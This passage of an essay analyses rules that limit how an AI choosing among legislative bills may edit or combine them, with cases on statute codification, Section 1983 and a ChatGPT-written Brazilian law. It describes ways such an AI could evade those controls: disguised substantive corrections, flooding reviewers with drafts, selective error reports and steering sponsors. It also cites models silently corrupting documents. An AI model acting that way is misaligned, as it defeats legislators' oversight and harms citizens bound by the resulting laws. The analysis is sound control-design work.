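5. Consent: it may merge bills if the sponsor of every provision it uses agrees.
6. Three swaps: it may replace up to three of a bill's twenty provisions with other bills' versions.
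7. Sponsored drafts: it may write anything, but a legislator has to sponsor the draft as a new bill and others have to review it.

The correction rule looks like the safest way to relax the whole-bill rule, and officials who edit statutes have long experience with it.

### Correcting a law without changing it

Congress passes laws one at a time, and the US House's Office of the Law Revision Counsel assembles them into a current text, the United States Code, arranged by subject in 54 titles. Its *Positive Law Codification* explains how the office rewrites a title in consistent language, fixes errors and drops expired provisions without changing the law's meaning or effect. Congress then enacts the new title and repeals the old text.

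The office's legal mandate goes further than fixing errors. The office must follow Congress's original purpose, but it must also remove ambiguities and contradictions, including imperfections "of substance". If a rent law can be read two ways, an editor who removes one reading has changed the law for tenants who relied on it.

The office publishes a table of what became of each old section, with notes on changes in wording, so that outsiders can check the work. It also takes comments before Congress votes. The process is slow. According to the office's presentation *Positive Law Codification* (2026), Congress has enacted 27 of the 54 titles, about a quarter of the Code, and later bills correct mistakes in them. In the other titles, the original statute prevails wherever it differs from the Code.

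Australia gives its editors less freedom. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Editorial changes reports* explains that they may correct spelling, punctuation, numbering and cross-references, but may not change a law's effect, resolve an ambiguity or rewrite anything. The office publishes its changes, and the first report, *Editorial Changes*, lists 38 from about four months of 2016. The largest group, nine changes, gave effect "as intended" to amendments that had misdescribed the text they were meant to alter, so an editor had to decide what parliament had intended. Seven more changed punctuation, which can also change a law's effect, as when a comma decides whether flats of any age qualify for a housing grant.

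### A clause that disappeared in 1874

Lawyers still disagree about a correction made 150 years ago to Section 1983, the American law under which people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. When Congress passed the law in 1871, it included a clause making officials liable regardless of any contrary state law or custom. Three years later, Congress enacted its first compilation of federal laws, which left the clause out.

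Jaicomo and Nelson (2026), in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity*, reconstruct how three lawyers condensed more than 13,000 pages of statutes into fewer than 2,700. A congressional committee decided it wanted no change in the law, so Congress hired another lawyer, Thomas Durant, who spent nine months undoing substantive changes. He made well over a hundred revisions but left Section 1983 as the three lawyers had written it. The House then held special night sessions to look for remaining changes. At one of them, a member compared the old and new versions of several civil rights provisions, including Section 1983, and praised the new text, and nobody objected.

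The missing clause matters because in 1967 the Supreme Court read a defense into Section 1983 that its text does not mention. Under the current form of this defense, called qualified immunity, officials owe no damages unless they violated "clearly established" law. Alexander Reinert argued in *Qualified Immunity’s Flawed Foundation* (2023) that Congress had meant the clause to rule out such defenses. Jaicomo and Nelson, two lawyers who also oppose the immunity, agree that Congress meant this but think removing the clause changed nothing. In their view, the clause only reinforced the statement that every person who violates the rights the statute protects shall be liable, and the revisers cut it to save space.

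In *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor William Baude replied to Reinert that Congress enacted the shorter text, so courts should presumably follow it even if the omission was a mistake. The same revision added the words "and laws" to Section 1983, probably by accident. The Supreme Court enforced those words in 1980, so people can use the section to enforce rights under federal statutes as well as constitutional rights. Jaicomo and Nelson answer that adding words is very different from cutting redundant ones.

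The added words, "and laws", are better evidence against the correction rule than the missing clause is. One can still argue that the omission had no effect, but the addition clearly had one, and the House passed it while meeting specially to find such changes. That review did catch other changes, and Congress restored a similar clause that the revisers had cut from a bankruptcy law.

Even an AI with no hidden aims might make mistakes while correcting a bill. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds of editing, the best models of early 2026 had corrupted about 25 percent of a document's content on average, through infrequent but severe errors that they did not report. Newer models may do better. Software that shows every change beside the original would expose such errors, but someone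 would still have to judge whether each change altered the law.

### The seven rules on five tests

The table asks the same five questions about each rule.

| Rule | Can it produce a policy nobody proposed? | Does it limit untried interactions? | Can an outsider check compliance? | How people have evaded it, or could | Good policies it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bills | No | Yes, it allows none | Yes, by comparing texts | Near-copies; bills written by other AIs | Every improvement and mixture |
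| Corrections | Not if the effect really stays the same | Yes, on the same condition | The text, but not the effect | Changes of substance that pass as corrections | Everything except repairs of slips |
| Settlements | Yes | No | Figures, but not wording | New matter and waivers; extreme bills that widen the range | Anything outside the range |
| Existing words | Yes, almost any | No | Yes, but the check proves little | Deletions that reverse or extend a law | Very few |
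| Consent | Yes | Only if sponsors notice them | Signatures, but not understanding | Ambiguous wording; tired signers | Mixtures that one sponsor refuses |
| Three swaps | Yes | Their number, but not their severity | Yes, by counting | One harmful swap; repeated rounds | Mixtures that need more swaps |
| Sponsored drafts | Yes | Only if reviewers notice them | Sponsorship, but not the quality of review | Sponsors who do not read or understand | Only drafts that no one will sponsor |

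The ban on new words allows far more laws than the three-swap limit, though it sounds stricter. Sponsored drafts can be worded just as freely, but at least a legislator has to put her name to each one.

The whole-bill rule fully preserves the tenfold limit on hidden harm, and so does the correction rule if no correction changes a bill's effect. The other five rules would let the AI combine bill 2's automatic approvals with bill 6's staff cut unless a person noticed the problem. That person would be bill 2's sponsor under the consent rule and a reviewer under the sponsorship rule.

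Under most of the rules, a law can pass an outsider's checks and still be dangerous. The whole-bill rule is the exception because the AI only has to leave the text unaltered for the rule's guarantee to hold, though the guarantee still depends on who submits the bills.

Some of the rules work better together. If the AI may make only three swaps, it can use provisions from at most four bills. A consent rule would then require at most four sponsors to sign, each checking how the new provisions affect her own.

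### What strict rules give up

Excluding mixtures can forfeit much of the possible gain. Suppose ten bills each contain their own version of the same twenty provisions. The true value of each version is drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a bill's value is the sum of its provisions' values. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. A bill's value has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points, so the best of the ten bills is worth about 4.5 × 1.54, or 6.9 points. A law with the best version of every provision is worth 20 × 1.54, or 30.8 points. Making the three most valuable swaps to the best bill raises its value to about 15 points. The whole-bill rule therefore gives up more than three-quarters of the possible gain, and the three-swap limit gives up about half.

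This example favors mixing, because it leaves out interactions between provisions and assumes that the AI scores each provision accurately. Ordinary scoring errors change the result little. If errors account for a tenth of the variation in the scores and also follow a bell curve, they account for about a tenth of the apparent gain, and the mixed law is still worth four times as much as the best bill. The case for strictness must therefore depend on interactions and on rare but enormous errors.

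Human proposals may also all be bad. If all ten bills would make housing worse, the AI should at least be able to choose existing law. Some bills may contradict themselves, for example by sending appeals to a tribunal that another provision abolishes. Under the whole-bill rule, the AI can only accept such a bill unchanged or reject it along with its good provisions.

Refusing a simple repair can hurt people. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the fifty states, which can exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal program. The sponsor may have meant to include them, but even the correction rule would forbid adding them because that would change the law's effect.

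The AI could instead report the mistake and let the sponsor refile the bill. The delay would usually be short, though it could matter in an emergency or at the end of a session. Reporting would also give the AI some influence, because it could help certain bills pass by pointing out errors only in those bills.

### What a sponsor's signature is worth

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law that ChatGPT had written. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that councillor Ramiro Rosário gave it a 289-character instruction asking for a bill to spare residents the cost of replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT wrote eight articles and added its own proposal that owners should not pay their water bills until the city had replaced the meter. Rosário liked the idea and kept it, "even though it wasn't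 mine". The Independent reports that he did not tell his 35 colleagues where the text came from. He believed the bill would never have reached a vote if he had.

Rosário understood the added proposal and chose to keep it, as a sponsorship rule requires. But he did not notice that the first draft was incomplete until the council's drafting office warned him. The subject was simple, and there is no sign that the law did any harm. Still, a sponsor who missed that an eight-article draft was unfinished might also miss an interaction between articles in a much longer one.

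Much therefore depends on the reviewers. The US House's Office of Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023–24, according to The Next Web, and had 78 lawyers the following year. That is about 670 texts per lawyer over two years, or more than one every working day. More than half of them have less than ten years' service. They already have to catch AI-written bills that confuse a tax credit with a tax deduction or cite the wrong statute. This leaves them little time to look for provisions that defeat one another.

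A sponsor short of time may rely on an AI's summary of the AI's draft. In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that fewer than 3 percent of the AI-written bill summaries her agency had tested met its standards (FedScoop, 2026). She was asking for money to buy better models, so the figure may reflect her staff's tools more than what AI can do.

Review also gets weaker as drafts multiply. Suppose reviewers have a 99 percent chance of catching each harmful draft, independent of the others. A single harmful draft then has a 1 percent chance of getting through, but if the AI submits a hundred harmful drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. A legislature could limit the number of drafts, much as X limits AI writers on Community Notes.

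It should also stop the AI that wrote a draft from later choosing among the bills. The AI would have written its draft to score well, so it would nearly always pick that draft, and only the sponsor and the reviewers could then keep the draft from becoming law.

### Advice that shapes the proposals

An AI can influence what people propose without drafting anything. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that Monique Priestley, a Vermont state legislator, used language models to study how other states protect the personal data they hold. This led her to a California law. After contacting the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, she introduced a bill based on that law. Under the whole-bill rule, her bill would count as a human proposal.

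It probably should, because she investigated the idea and adapted a law that people had written. But the same AI may advise every sponsor. Suppose one housing bill in ten would normally include automatic approval of applications, but an AI recommends it to all ten sponsors and persuades half of them. The AI that chooses among the bills still follows the whole-bill rule, and the tenfold limit still holds, but that limit depends on the average harm, which may have risen.

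Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that language models learn from existing laws and may therefore discourage legislators from trying anything new. This is a drawback for a legislature that wants better ideas, but it partly serves the purpose of the restriction, because suggestions that resemble existing laws stay closer to what people would have proposed anyway.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognized a similar problem with oracles. They wrote that the worst questions to ask an oracle that picks from a fixed list are those where naming an outcome can make it happen. For example, if an AI predicts that bill 4 will pass, undecided members may vote for it to join the winning side.

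Besides the fixed list, they propose a "counterfactual" oracle. It earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what later happens. It earns nothing for answers that people read, so using them to steer anyone would not increase its reward. In a simulation, such an oracle learned to predict company profits accurately when its predictions stayed secret, but its published predictions were wrong because publishing them changed the profits. A legislature could use this design for forecasts that it can check later, such as rents or the number of new homes. The design would not work for advice on what a bill should contain, because there is no correct answer to compare the advice with.

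### Where the two cases agree and conflict

Supporters of strict and loose rules should agree that a ban on new words achieves very little by itself. Both have reason to want every change published, to let the AI report errors it may not fix, and to prevent the AI that writes a bill from also choosing it.

The strict and lenient sides disagree most about good mixtures of provisions. The strict side accepts missing some improvements because allowing mixtures carries a risk with no known limit. The lenient side can reply that people also suffer under bad laws that nobody repairs. Which side is right may depend on whether the legislature could undo a mistake. It can repeal a rent rule after a year, but it cannot easily restore a marsh once people live on it. The legislature could allow mixtures of provisions that are easy to reverse and require whole bills for the rest, although someone would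 have to decide which provisions belong in each group.

The two sides also disagree about how much human approval is worth. Labour's delegates improved their Brexit text in 2018 by arguing over it. Rosário received a finished text. Habermolt's users do too, and Low and colleagues found that they rarely revise what their agents write. Approval seems to protect people much more when they have worked on a text themselves than when they receive it complete. A legislature that allows sponsored drafts could require each sponsor to explain the bill, provision by provision, to opponents who have studied it.
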